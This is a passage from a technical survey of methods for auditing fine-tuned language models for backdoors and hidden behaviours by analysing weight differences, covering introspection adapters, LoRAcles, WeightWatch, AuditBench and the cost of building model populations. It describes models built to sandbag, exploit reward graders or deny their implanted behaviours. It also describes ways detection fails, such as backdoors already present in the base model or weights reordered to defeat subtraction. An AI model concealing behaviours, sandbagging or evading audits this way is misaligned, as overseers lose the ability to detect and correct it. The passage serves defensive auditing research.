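| Base models | Llama-3.2-3B | One each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families |
| Features | 5, from the sum of the four attention updates | 20, five for each attention update |
| Classifiers | 1 | 1 per family |
| Test adapters | 50 clean, 50 poisoned | 50 clean, 50 poisoned per family |
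| Accuracy | 97% | 100% |

Separate features for each matrix preserve information that can be lost when the changes are added together. If training changes the query matrix by M and the key matrix by −M, for example, the sum is zero. In the later experiments, the most informative statistic and matrix varied between model families, so the first version's heavy reliance on kurtosis and energy concentration may not suit other models.

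Some of the first version's claims did not hold up. It presented rank 16 as a sweet spot, with the signal too weak at lower ranks and too diluted at higher ones. In the later version, a combined measure of how well clean and poisoned adapters separate was 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32. The choice of layer mattered far more, since the same measure was only 0.07 at layer 9. The figures in the first version's worked example are also inconsistent. It lists a leading singular value of 8.5, an energy concentration of 0.92 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3. By the paper's definitions, the first two figures imply that the singular values sum to about 9.2, and a Frobenius norm cannot exceed that sum.

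Both accuracy figures come from closed-world tests, which used new adapters but the same triggers and training recipes as the training set. The samples were also small. The first version flagged one of 50 clean adapters, a false positive rate of 2%. The later version made no errors on any family, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 5.8% would still flag none of 50 clean adapters one time in 20.

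The later version also gives evidence of what the signal is. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction of the output matrix's update in the Llama adapters and listed the 20 words or word fragments it promoted most. The poisoned adapters had learned to print a message about hacking. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a fragment of that message ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was almost always missing from the list, although the detector still separated the adapters. So an auditor can sometimes read the payload directly from the weights, but only when the poisoning was heavy.

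The signal depended strongly on the base model. In a comparison of 2,104 adapters, those for the same base had similar statistics whether or not they were poisoned. Their average cosine similarity was 0.32, compared with −0.15 for adapters of different bases. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.) Poisoning shifted the statistics consistently within each family, but the poisoned adapters did not cluster together across families. This matches the finding about model trees, even though the calculation did not use the base's weights.

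### Monitoring a single delta

PEFTGuard and the spectral detector both need hundreds of labelled models fine-tuned from the same base. WeightWatch, the method Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) present in *Watch the Weights*, needs only one fine-tuned model, its base and some ordinary inputs.

WeightWatch takes the deltas of two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the feed-forward output matrix. It decomposes each delta and keeps the 20 strongest output directions u, 40 per layer, along which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. While the model runs, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers for each word. It records the lowest and highest values seen in normal use and flags any input that produces a value outside that range.

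Zhong and Raghunathan derive a limit on false alarms with the same ranking argument that gives a conformal p-value. The newest of n exchangeable inputs sets a new minimum or maximum along one direction with probability 2/n, so the chance of a false alarm across t directions is at most 2t/n. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, that limit is 4%. The reference set consists of inputs to one model rather than other models, so a developer can collect thousands of examples. The guarantee therefore limits how often the monitor flags a harmless prompt, but it gives no error rate for concluding that a model contains a backdoor.

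The test models had backdoors that switched off their refusals of harmful requests. Some had been poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The monitor calibrated its ranges on real and synthetic chat conversations.

| Fine-tuning method | Kind of trigger | Triggered inputs flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary chats |
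|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four kinds | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | Several alternative triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | Three kinds | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | Fixed trigger | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 67%. They attribute the low figure to trigger words that were common in the calibration chats, including "2024" and "OpenAI". With rarer words, the share of triggered prompts flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%. But even with rarer words, only 70% were flagged by the end of the answer, so common words cannot be the whole explanation.

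The directions carry useful information beyond the size of the change. On the five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, the monitor caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts. A simpler method, which measured only how far the activations had moved from those of the base model, caught 11.5% to 97.4%.

Results for the fully fine-tuned models depended on how well they were made. An earlier set, trained on a small and uneven dataset, often produced incoherent text, and the monitor had flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of inputs for the three kinds of trigger by the end of the answer. The workshop abstract of *Watch the Weights* reported a false positive rate below 1.2%, and the later paper reports one below 1%. In the improved set, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger, so the backdoor was a large part of what the model learned. In a commercial model's post-training, a backdoor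 might be a tiny part of the change and fall outside the top 20 directions.

Zhong and Raghunathan analysed three commercial or research models, from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. They ran a million conversations through each and had another language model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each direction. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama two. On prompts where emoji were suitable, Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. So the deltas of real post-trained models contain readable information about behaviour.

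No direction received a political description, although political material made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's sampled fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the material may not have changed the model's behaviour. An auditor would need an independent test to tell whether that is the reason or whether the top directions failed to capture a behaviour. Because the descriptions come from conversations, the audit will also miss any backdoor whose trigger never occurs in those conversations.

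### A backdoor that is already in the base

Suppose pretraining leaves a backdoor in the base as a change D, so that W_base = W_clean + D. A developer then fine-tunes the model innocently, which adds F. The delta is

ΔW = (W_clean + D + F) − (W_clean + D) = F.

The backdoor cancels exactly, so even a perfect classifier of deltas would label the fine-tuning as clean. Training on more siblings doesn't help, because every sibling carries D regardless of its label.

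Later training could leave an indirect trace by strengthening or suppressing the backdoor. WeightWatch can sometimes detect such suppression. When Zhong and Raghunathan tested three models that had undergone unlearning (training to remove particular knowledge or behaviour), WeightWatch flagged between 36% and 95% of prompts on the removed topics. But if fine-tuning doesn't affect a hidden behaviour, the weight change contains no trace of it. The experiments above don't test this case, because all their backdoors were introduced during fine-tuning.

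### A missing or mistaken base

If the developer has not released the base, the auditor can decompose the target's raw weights instead. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this and found that detection ranged from perfect for some models to near random for others. An auditor with one target and no known trigger would not know how well detection worked on that target.

The weights of another release from the same base can partly substitute for the base weights. Subtracting them cancels the base and leaves ΔW₁ − ΔW₂. But this difference mixes two rounds of fine-tuning, and a backdoor that both releases share may also cancel.

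An auditor may also subtract the wrong base. If the target came from W₀ and the auditor subtracts V₀, the result is ΔW + (W₀ − V₀). When the two bases come from separate pretraining runs, the error is large and easy to notice. Horwitz and colleagues assigned models to trees by finding the nearest cluster of weights, and made no mistakes on their test collection. A checkpoint from slightly earlier or later in the same run is harder to rule out because it lies close to the true base. The delta then looks plausible but includes some extra training or lacks some.

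An attacker could deliberately create a mismatch by reordering a model's hidden units. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes subtraction meaningless, since each weight now lines up with an unrelated one. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this defeats their method, but point out that the delta would become suspiciously large. The auditor would then know something was wrong, but would have to restore the original order before looking for a backdoor.

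### A base that is one checkpoint among many

The word "base" suggests a clean break between pretraining and what follows. In practice a developer may train a model in many stages and choose one checkpoint to publish as the base. If the checkpoints are W₀, W₁, …, W_T, the total change is the sum of the changes made at each stage:

W_T − W₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W_T − W_{T−1}).

An auditor who subtracts a late checkpoint gets a small delta in which a recent backdoor should stand out, but the delta leaves out everything that happened earlier in training. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint covers more of the model's history but mixes a backdoor with far more legitimate training. Subtracting the random starting weights would cover all of training but bring back the full variation that subtraction was supposed to remove.

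Measuring the change from too early a base can make a monitor miss a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor adds a direction with a singular value of 2 during one stage, when no other direction changes by more than 1.5. It ranks first in that stage's delta. But if 20 unrelated directions each reach a singular value of 5 over the whole run, the backdoor ranks no higher than 21st in the total delta, and a monitor that keeps the top 20 will discard it.

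A developer with all the checkpoints can avoid this problem by examining the weight change from each stage separately. This requires a separate set of reference models for each stage, made by repeating that stage from its starting checkpoint. An outsider who has only the published base and the final model can measure only the combined weight change from all stages.

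## Building a population from the target's own base

An auditor with access to the target's base model can pick a few hundred or a few thousand behaviours, train a separate copy of the base to show each one, and train a detector on the resulting model organisms. The auditor can then apply the detector to the target, which started from the same weights as the model organisms.

Building a population from the target's own base requires the base's weights, enough computing power to fine-tune it many times, and a list of behaviours worth planting. It gives the auditor enough siblings (models fine-tuned from the same base) to train a classifier on, and the auditor can also train clean siblings to set the classifier's threshold. The method cannot provide a confirmed bad frontier model.

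Since the auditor knows exactly what each organism learned, each organism's label can be a sentence, such as "I downplay fire risks", instead of "clean" or "backdoored". Most of the detectors below therefore produce descriptions, which are easier to follow up than scores because the auditor can test the target for the described behaviour.

### Describing a delta in words

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They start from a model M, fine-tune copies M₁ to Mₙ, and fix the right answer yᵢ to a question q about each copy. If the question is "What topic have you been trained on?", the answer might be "Harry Potter". They make the organism by working backwards from the answer: a language model plays a Harry Potter fan, and the copy trains on what it writes. Then they train a single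 LoRA adapter A to minimise

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A),

where P is the probability that organism i gives the right answer once A has joined its weights. The organisms stay frozen, and the same A has to work for all of them. An adapter trained this way is an introspector.

Using an introspector looks like interviewing the model, but it also amounts to reading the delta. Weight changes add up in any order, so

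(M + ΔWᵢ) + A = (M + A) + ΔWᵢ.

On the right, M + A is a fixed interpreter and the delta is its input. An introspector is therefore similar to a weight classifier, except that it outputs sentences instead of labels. It doesn't need a separate encoder to convert billions of numbers into a form a language model can use.

For their main experiment, Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 rank-1 adapters for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. Each adapter gave its model a favourite topic, which the model worked into its answers only when the prompt began with a "SEP code" whose first three digits were correct. They trained the introspector on 4,660 of the adapters, then had it name the topics of the other 100. A judge model scored its answers from 1 to 5.

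| Method | Code trigger, as in training | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the organism directly | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Guess from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

The introspector did about as well as a questioner who already knew the trigger. It also worked on adapters of higher rank than any in its training set and on fully fine-tuned versions of Gemma3-4B, though less well on those of Qwen3-4B.

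In all of these tests the organism still had a favourite topic, as did every organism used in training. The introspector's training therefore included no case where the right answer was "none", and nothing in it discourages the introspector from naming a topic for a clean model. The same was true of a second experiment, in which the introspector was asked for a headline and each of the 8,860 adapters had learned about one invented news event.

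### A benchmark of models that deny their behaviour

The AuditBench model organisms are a harder test because they were trained not to confess to their implanted behaviours. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, one for every combination of two ways to implant it and two ways to conceal it. Transcript distillation implants a behaviour by training on conversations that display it, while synthetic document fine-tuning trains on invented documents that describe it. The post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* explains that the designers concealed the behaviour either by fine-tuning the model on transcripts with the confessions removed or by using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which pushes a model toward the cleaned answers and away from the confessions. All 56 models are LoRA fine-tunes.

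Anthropic built the main set of AuditBench models on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and repeated it on a Qwen3 model. In the standard evaluation, a language-model agent talks to the target, uses whatever auditing tool it has, and submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess matches the implanted behaviour. Anthropic found that a tool can turn up relevant evidence and still not help, because the agent may underuse the tool or fail to turn the evidence into a correct hypothesis. All 56 models have an implanted behaviour, so the success rate on AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms on clean models.

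### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Introspection Adapters* that Diff Interpretation Tuning did not generalise to behaviours unlike those in its training set. They kept its training objective but used larger models and a more varied population, mostly built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Category | Organisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
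| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Obscured malign behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, among harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

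Shenoy and colleagues also added a second training stage. The introspector first learns from 90% of the organisms, as in Diff Interpretation Tuning, with about 100 differently worded questions. It then answers questions about the remaining 10%, and a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10. They pair answers that scored at least 7 with answers that scored at least two points lower, and train the introspector to prefer the better answer in each pair. This technique, direct preference optimization, is meant to discourage plausible but made-up answers.

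On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspector, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. The introspector produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. However, Shenoy and colleagues used a version trained on six of the eight categories because it gave the best overall performance. For the sandbagging test below, they used a seven-category version, which performed better on that test. An auditor with a single unlabelled target has no results to guide that choice.

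They then tried models that other researchers had designed, or whose training differed sharply from the population's.

| Target | Result | What the descriptions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher | Five guesses included the right behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven models | The cipher |
| A model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (an automated grader used in training) | 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the introspector | The overall aim of scoring well with the grader |
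| Two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute | 33.0% of answers mentioned sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that do not sandbag | Which tasks the models fail, and when |

The sandbagging case comes closest to the problem of auditing one model. Ten other detection methods had failed on the two target models, so doubling the rate of sandbagging reports is an advance. But the comparison models were other organisms with hidden behaviours, and Shenoy and colleagues had no benign models on the 70-billion-parameter base to use as a control. They also concede that the two targets may share some incidental feature with the sandbagging organisms in the training set. Most of the reports described a password that unlocks correct answers, which supports that suspicion because this pattern was in the training set but not in the targets.

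Subtracting the base cancels any behaviour it already had, but an introspector runs with the complete target, so it might still detect such a behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by using an AuditBench model as the base. They fine-tuned new organisms from it and trained an introspector on those, without ever labelling the behaviour they all inherited. When they applied the introspector to the base itself, 8% to 10% of its answers described the inherited behaviour. The rate was 22% to 26% when the same behaviours were added after the introspector was trained, and zero without an introspector. The test covered only two behaviours.

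The introspector is also least trustworthy on the base. Shenoy and colleagues report a high false positive rate on models that lack the behaviours in the training set, and many of the behaviours it attributed to the base were false and came from that set. One remedy is to include more harmless organisms, but when the training set included benign roleplay, the average share of answers that correctly described the misaligned behaviours in AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%.

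With an introspector, accuracy on new organisms from familiar categories rose with model size, from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an introspector, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size. Training on a more varied population also helped, but mostly with familiar behaviours. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training on seven categories instead of one raised the score on new organisms of familiar kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the score rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then levelled off.

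The introspector may not have to learn much, since a rank-1 adapter in a single layer kept about 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the model already contains most of the information about its own behaviour, and that the adapter prompts it to state that information. If they are right, the method depends on how well the target represents its own behaviour, and the population serves mainly to elicit that information.

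### Reading adapters as if they were text

Having to write and check each behaviour by hand limits the size of a population. In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training each adapter on a few documents from ordinary pretraining text. A language model can then write the label, which is a set of questions and answers about those documents. They trained their interpreters on up to 100,000 such adapters, for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B.

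A LoRAcle doesn't run the fine-tuned model. It is a language model, with an adapter of its own, that receives another adapter's weights as part of its prompt. *LoRAcle*, the model card for a version based on Qwen3-Coder-30B, describes the conversion. Singular value decomposition extracts the 16 strongest directions from each of seven kinds of weight matrix in each of 48 layers, which makes 16 × 7 × 48 = 5,376 directions. Each one takes up a position in the prompt where a word fragment would normally stand. If h is the list of numbers that the model computes at that position, an early layer replaces it with

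h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the direction and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers. Dividing by ‖v‖ discards the singular value, so the interpreter receives the directions in order of strength but not the strengths themselves. Those strengths are what most of the spectral statistics in the previous section measured.

To check that the interpreter uses this input, the card's developers tested it on 181 organisms absent from its training. The average loss on the right answer was 1.80 with the organism's own directions, 2.49 with random numbers and 2.68 with another organism's directions. Each token of the right answer was therefore about 2.4 times as probable, in the geometric average, with the organism's own directions as with another's. Another organism's directions raised the loss more than random numbers did, so the interpreter was evidently relying on what the directions encoded.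 It identified topics and facts more reliably than names, and sometimes described the right event with the wrong person.

Because the interpreter receives only the delta, the target's training not to confess cannot directly shape the answers. But like other classifiers of deltas, the interpreter cannot detect a behaviour that was already in the base. Its input is also specific to one base, and according to the card, directions from a different base will not transfer.

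De Schamphelaere and colleagues claim the best results to date on AuditBench and the first non-trivial success at naming semantic triggers, which depend on the meaning of a prompt instead of a fixed string. They report that performance improves smoothly as the number of adapters grows to 100,000, and that LoRAcles can describe some behaviours learned through full fine-tuning. They also acknowledge that LoRAcles are prone to hallucinations and bring out only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. This limitation applies to frontier models because their post-training is broad.

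The project's model cards report less encouraging results for smaller versions. ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* describes an interpreter trained on 25,000 adapters for Qwen3-14B. The interpreter gave six answers about each AuditBench model, and at least one was correct for 27 of the 56 models (48.2%). Only 13.1% of all its answers were correct. An auditor who knew nothing else about the target would therefore get mostly wrong descriptions and couldn't tell which one to believe.

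The 48.2% is probably too high as well, because it comes from the training checkpoint that scored highest on AuditBench itself. A separate test with the same number of directions per matrix gave 35.7%. According to the card, judging answers against loosely paraphrased descriptions inflates scores by 1.3 to 2.5 times. An earlier version scored zero because its training adapters used a different convention for scaling their updates, so the interpreter could not use the directions.

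More adapters helped, but slowly. *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* compares interpreters trained on populations of five sizes.

| Adapters in training | AuditBench models with at least one correct answer | Correct answers on AuditBench | Correct answers, average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 14.3% | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| 5,000 | 25.0% | 8.3% | 11.4% |
| 7,500 | 19.6% | 7.1% | 11.5% |
| 10,000 | 23.2% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
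| 25,000 | 30.4% | 9.8% | 13.6% |

Using ten times as many adapters doubled the share of correct answers on AuditBench but barely changed the four-set average. The card calls the AuditBench trend "cleanly monotonic", although it dips at 7,500. Larger populations also meant more training steps, so part of the gain may come from longer training.

### When the introspector memorises its population

A few hundred organisms are a small training set for a model with billions of parameters. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) reproduced the training of introspection adapters on 520 of the Qwen3-14B organisms that Shenoy and colleagues had released. After 300 steps, the introspector had seen each organism about 18 times and its training loss had fallen below 0.01. Its score on AuditBench peaked at about the same point and then declined slightly. The introspector had begun to memorise the descriptions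 of individual organisms, which does not help it describe a new target.

Their remedy, developed at Google DeepMind, creates extra organisms without any extra fine-tuning. Given two organisms with weights θᵢ and θⱼ, it takes their average,

θ̃ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ,

with λ between 0 and 1. Models fine-tuned from the same base can usually survive such averaging, and the result tends to show a mixture of both behaviours. For AuditBench, Boëlle and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and had a language model merge the two descriptions. One organism wrote in metaphors of frozen lakes and another mentioned people whose surnames begin with M, so their average gets a single sentence that covers both habits. The 520 organisms gave 16,778 merged descriptions.

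Boëlle and colleagues measured the verbalization rate, the share of a model's answers that a judge accepts as pointing to the hidden behaviour. When averaged organisms made up 75% of the training examples, the introspector kept improving for longer and its best rate on AuditBench was 4.7 percentage points higher. They report a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%.

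| How AuditBench implanted and concealed the behaviour | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, KTO | 7.3 | 44% |
| Transcripts, supervised fine-tuning | 5.1 | 28% |
| Synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 19% |
| Synthetic documents, KTO | 0.36 | 4.4% |

In the last row, even the ordinary introspector did barely better than no introspector. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that the models in that row are too unlike the population for mixtures of its members to help. Averaging fills in the space between existing organisms, but it cannot add a behaviour or a training method that none of them has.

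The judge was also lenient. It was instructed to accept an answer that merely pointed an auditor toward the right area, so a rate of 20% does not mean that a fifth of the answers named the behaviour. A human grader agreed with the judge on 89 of 100 answers.

Boëlle and colleagues also tested targets whose training recipe differed from the population's. They first repeated the hidden-topic experiment of Goel and colleagues on Gemma 3 1B. An introspector trained on rank-1 adapters scored 4.73 out of 5 on new rank-1 adapters and between 4.57 and 4.64 on adapters of ranks 2 to 64. Averaging raised the scores slightly at every rank.

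A second experiment used adapters for 987 language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. The introspector was trained on rank-16 adapters, and its answers were again graded from 1 to 5.

| Base | Rank of test adapters | Ordinary training | With averaged organisms | With randomly rescaled deltas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 4.63 | 4.82 | 4.68 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 4.64 | 4.87 | 4.80 |
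| Gemma 3 1B | 64 | 4.63 | 4.89 | 4.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 4.30 | 4.61 | not given |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 4.42 | 4.75 | not given |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64 | 4.42 | 4.72 | not given |

Multiplying each delta by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 gave much of the same gain here but, unlike averaging, did not raise the peak score on AuditBench. Adding random noise to the weights made almost no difference.

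Boëlle and colleagues then changed the learning rate and the number of passes over the data for the test adapters. Both changes reduced the introspector's performance. The version with averaged organisms recovered faster as the training population grew, including when the rank changed at the same time. But every test task also had an adapter in the training set, trained on different examples. The experiment therefore measures whether an introspector can identify a familiar task after unfamiliar training, which is easier than describing a behaviour absent from its training set. Boëlle and colleagues list larger changes, such as from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, as an open challenge.

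### Two opposite fine-tunes

An auditor who suspects one particular behaviour can manage with a population of two. Contrastive weight steering, a method designed mainly for changing how models behave, trains one copy of the base on answers that show a trait and another on answers that show its opposite. A system prompt produces both sets of answers to the same simple questions, and the training data leaves the prompt out. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's gives a direction,

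w = θ₊ − θ₋.

The subtraction removes what the two fine-tunes have in common. Suppose both learn the same change c from the format and subject of the questions, while the trait adds b to one and −b to the other. Then w = (c + b) − (c − b) = 2b. The auditor computes the cosine similarity between w and the target's delta. A clearly positive value suggests that the target's fine-tuning moved it toward the trait.

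One test of the method used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. It compared directions for "evil" behaviour with the deltas of models trained on either harmful data or control data. The similarity separated the two groups with a few exceptions, without anyone having to find a prompt that made the models misbehave.

The developers doubt that a single, possibly unreliable number for evilness would give anyone enough to act on. The number is also hard to interpret without clean siblings for comparison. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√n, or 0.00003 for a billion weights, so almost any real pair of fine-tunes will look related by that standard. For example, two harmless fine-tunes might both move a model toward shorter answers.

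The method also misses any behaviour the auditor didn't think to suspect, whereas an introspector can describe behaviour nobody asked about. Testing twenty suspicions requires twenty pairs of fine-tunes, which is still far fewer than a full population. And if a model's bad behaviour came from its reasoning while answering, instead of from a disposition that training had strengthened, the delta might not contain the direction at all.

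### What a population costs

Shenoy and colleagues say their method has a high upfront cost but give no figure. The following estimate uses the sizes of their training sets and several assumptions.

Their backdoor organisms trained for two passes over 2,500 to 3,000 examples. The rare-quirk organisms had 10,000 examples each, and the heuristic ones at most 1,000. Assuming two passes and about 2,000 examples where the paper leaves these out, the average organism processed about 7,000 examples. At an assumed 500 tokens (word fragments) per example, 682 organisms make

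682 × 7,000 × 500 ≈ 2.4 billion tokens.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and somewhat fewer for an adapter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training the whole population takes about 10²¹ operations. A current data-centre graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 700 hours, which costs about $2,100 at an assumed price of $3 an hour.

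The same calculation applies to a LoRAcle. The organisms for the Qwen3-Coder version trained for only 16 steps each. If each adapter processed 50,000 tokens, 100,000 adapters would process 5 billion in total. The last row of the table below instead assumes 99 clean siblings, the minimum for a false alarm rate of 1%, that each go through a realistic post-training of 100 billion tokens. That length is illustrative, since developers rarely publish how many tokens they use.

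| Population (all figures are estimates) | Tokens | GPU-hours at 70 billion parameters | Cost at 70 billion | Cost at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 682 varied organisms | 2.4 billion | 700 | $2,100 | $30,000 |
| 100,000 briefly trained adapters | 5 billion | 1,500 | $4,400 | $63,000 |
| 99 siblings with long post-training | 9.9 trillion | 2.9 million | $8.7 million | $124 million |

The last column assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which would reduce the arithmetic proportionally, though the GPUs must still hold all the weights in memory. The estimates leave out failed runs, staff time, and generating and filtering the training examples. Including these could easily make the figures in the first two rows several times larger. Training the introspector adds little because it uses only about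 100 short answers per organism.

Shenoy and colleagues kept all of their AuditBench performance when they trained on 40% of the organisms, which would reduce the compute in the first row to about 280 GPU-hours. On a smaller model, reducing the number of question-and-answer examples from 100 to 12 lowered the share of correct answers by only 6%. Averaged organisms require no fine-tuning.

The expense recurs with each new base, because an introspector or a LoRAcle works only with the base it was trained for. A company that releases dozens of fine-tuned versions of one base can spread the cost over all of them, while an auditor interested in a single flagship model pays the full cost to audit that one model. Even so, anyone with access to a frontier model's base could afford a population of quick fine-tunes. A population given post-training like the target's would cost thousands of times more.

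## Whether test fine-tunes resemble a frontier model's post-training

A detector trained on quick, inexpensive fine-tunes is useful for a frontier model only if that model's delta resembles the deltas of those fine-tunes. Boëlle and colleagues treat unfamiliar training as a shift in the distribution of an introspector's inputs, but they tested only a few of the ways a frontier model's post-training differs from a test fine-tune.

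### One behaviour against thousands

| | Typical model organism | Frontier model's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | A low-rank adapter's worth | Usually every parameter |
| Length | From 16 training steps to some thousands of examples | Often months, in several stages |
| Training signal | Supervised examples | Supervised examples, preferences and reinforcement learning |
| Content | One behaviour, or a few documents | Thousands of skills, facts and habits |

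We can estimate how much the last row matters by assuming that post-training teaches n behaviours, each through an update of the same size, and all in orthogonal directions. The sum of these updates is √n times as long as any one of them, so the cosine similarity between one behaviour's update and the whole delta is 1/√n. That is 1 for a model organism with a single behaviour and 0.01 for a model with 10,000. This is only a rough guide because real behaviours overlap and differ in size, but a harmful behaviour that the developer's own tests missed is unlikely to have one of the largest updates.

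### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can teach a model the same task equally well and still change its weights differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the two methods on RoBERTa, fine-tuned for six text-classification tasks, and on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on code or mathematics. They decomposed each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, took the ten strongest directions of the new matrix, and looked for a match to each among all the directions of the old one. A new direction y is an intruder dimension if

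maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where x₁, x₂, … are the old directions and ε is a chosen threshold. The old directions span the whole space, so y can't be unrelated to all of them together, but it can be spread thinly across them. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector divided equally among 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

On Llama-2-7B, adapters with ranks up to 256 had intruder dimensions among their ten strongest directions. Fully fine-tuned models almost never did, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, where a direction easily qualifies as one. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted existing strong directions, while LoRA and four of its variants added new ones. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had no intruder dimensions and closely resembled full fine-tuning, but they appeared at every rank when Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed LoRA's scaling constant α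 at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank.

A detector trained on adapters may therefore have learned to rely on a kind of direction that a fully fine-tuned target lacks. However, Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed the complete weight matrices, whereas a LoRAcle receives directions from the delta alone. A fully fine-tuned model's delta also has a strongest direction, even if that direction does not stand out in the complete matrix. So their result shows that the two kinds of update differ in structure, but not that a detector trained on one must fail on the other.

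The strongest new direction may also matter less to the task than its size suggests. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this in one Llama-2-7B model with a rank-256 adapter for mathematics, reducing the strongest new direction in each matrix (the top "intruder dimension") to 30% of its strength. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, while the forgetting caused by fine-tuning fell by 33.3%. Much of that direction's strength was a side effect of the training method, and a detector that ranks directions by strength would put it first.

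Low rank does not in itself make a test fine-tune unrealistic. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters have enough capacity for the dataset sizes typical of post-training, but fall short in settings that resemble pretraining. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter recovered 73% to 90% of what a full-parameter fine-tune of Qwen-2.5-32B achieved on reasoning benchmarks. These results concern what an adapter can learn, but a developer who trains every parameter may still produce a high-rank update, and the auditor has to examine that update.

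### Traces of narrow training

Model organisms are also easy to interpret because their training data is so uniform. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some gave harmful advice, some hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

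Minder and colleagues ran each organism and its starting model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the starting model's middle-layer activations from the organism's and averaged the differences over all samples. This gave five vectors per organism, computed from text unrelated to its fine-tuning.

They interpreted the vectors in two ways. Patchscope inserts a vector into the model's activations while it processes a simple prompt, and records which words the model then predicts. Steering adds an enlarged copy of the vector to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions. When they steered the cat-loving model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

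An agent based on GPT-5 received the word lists and the steered answers, questioned the models, and then guessed what the fine-tuning had been for. A grader scored each guess from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject.

| Information given to the agent | Questions allowed | Organisms scoring at least 2 | Organisms scoring at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
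| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

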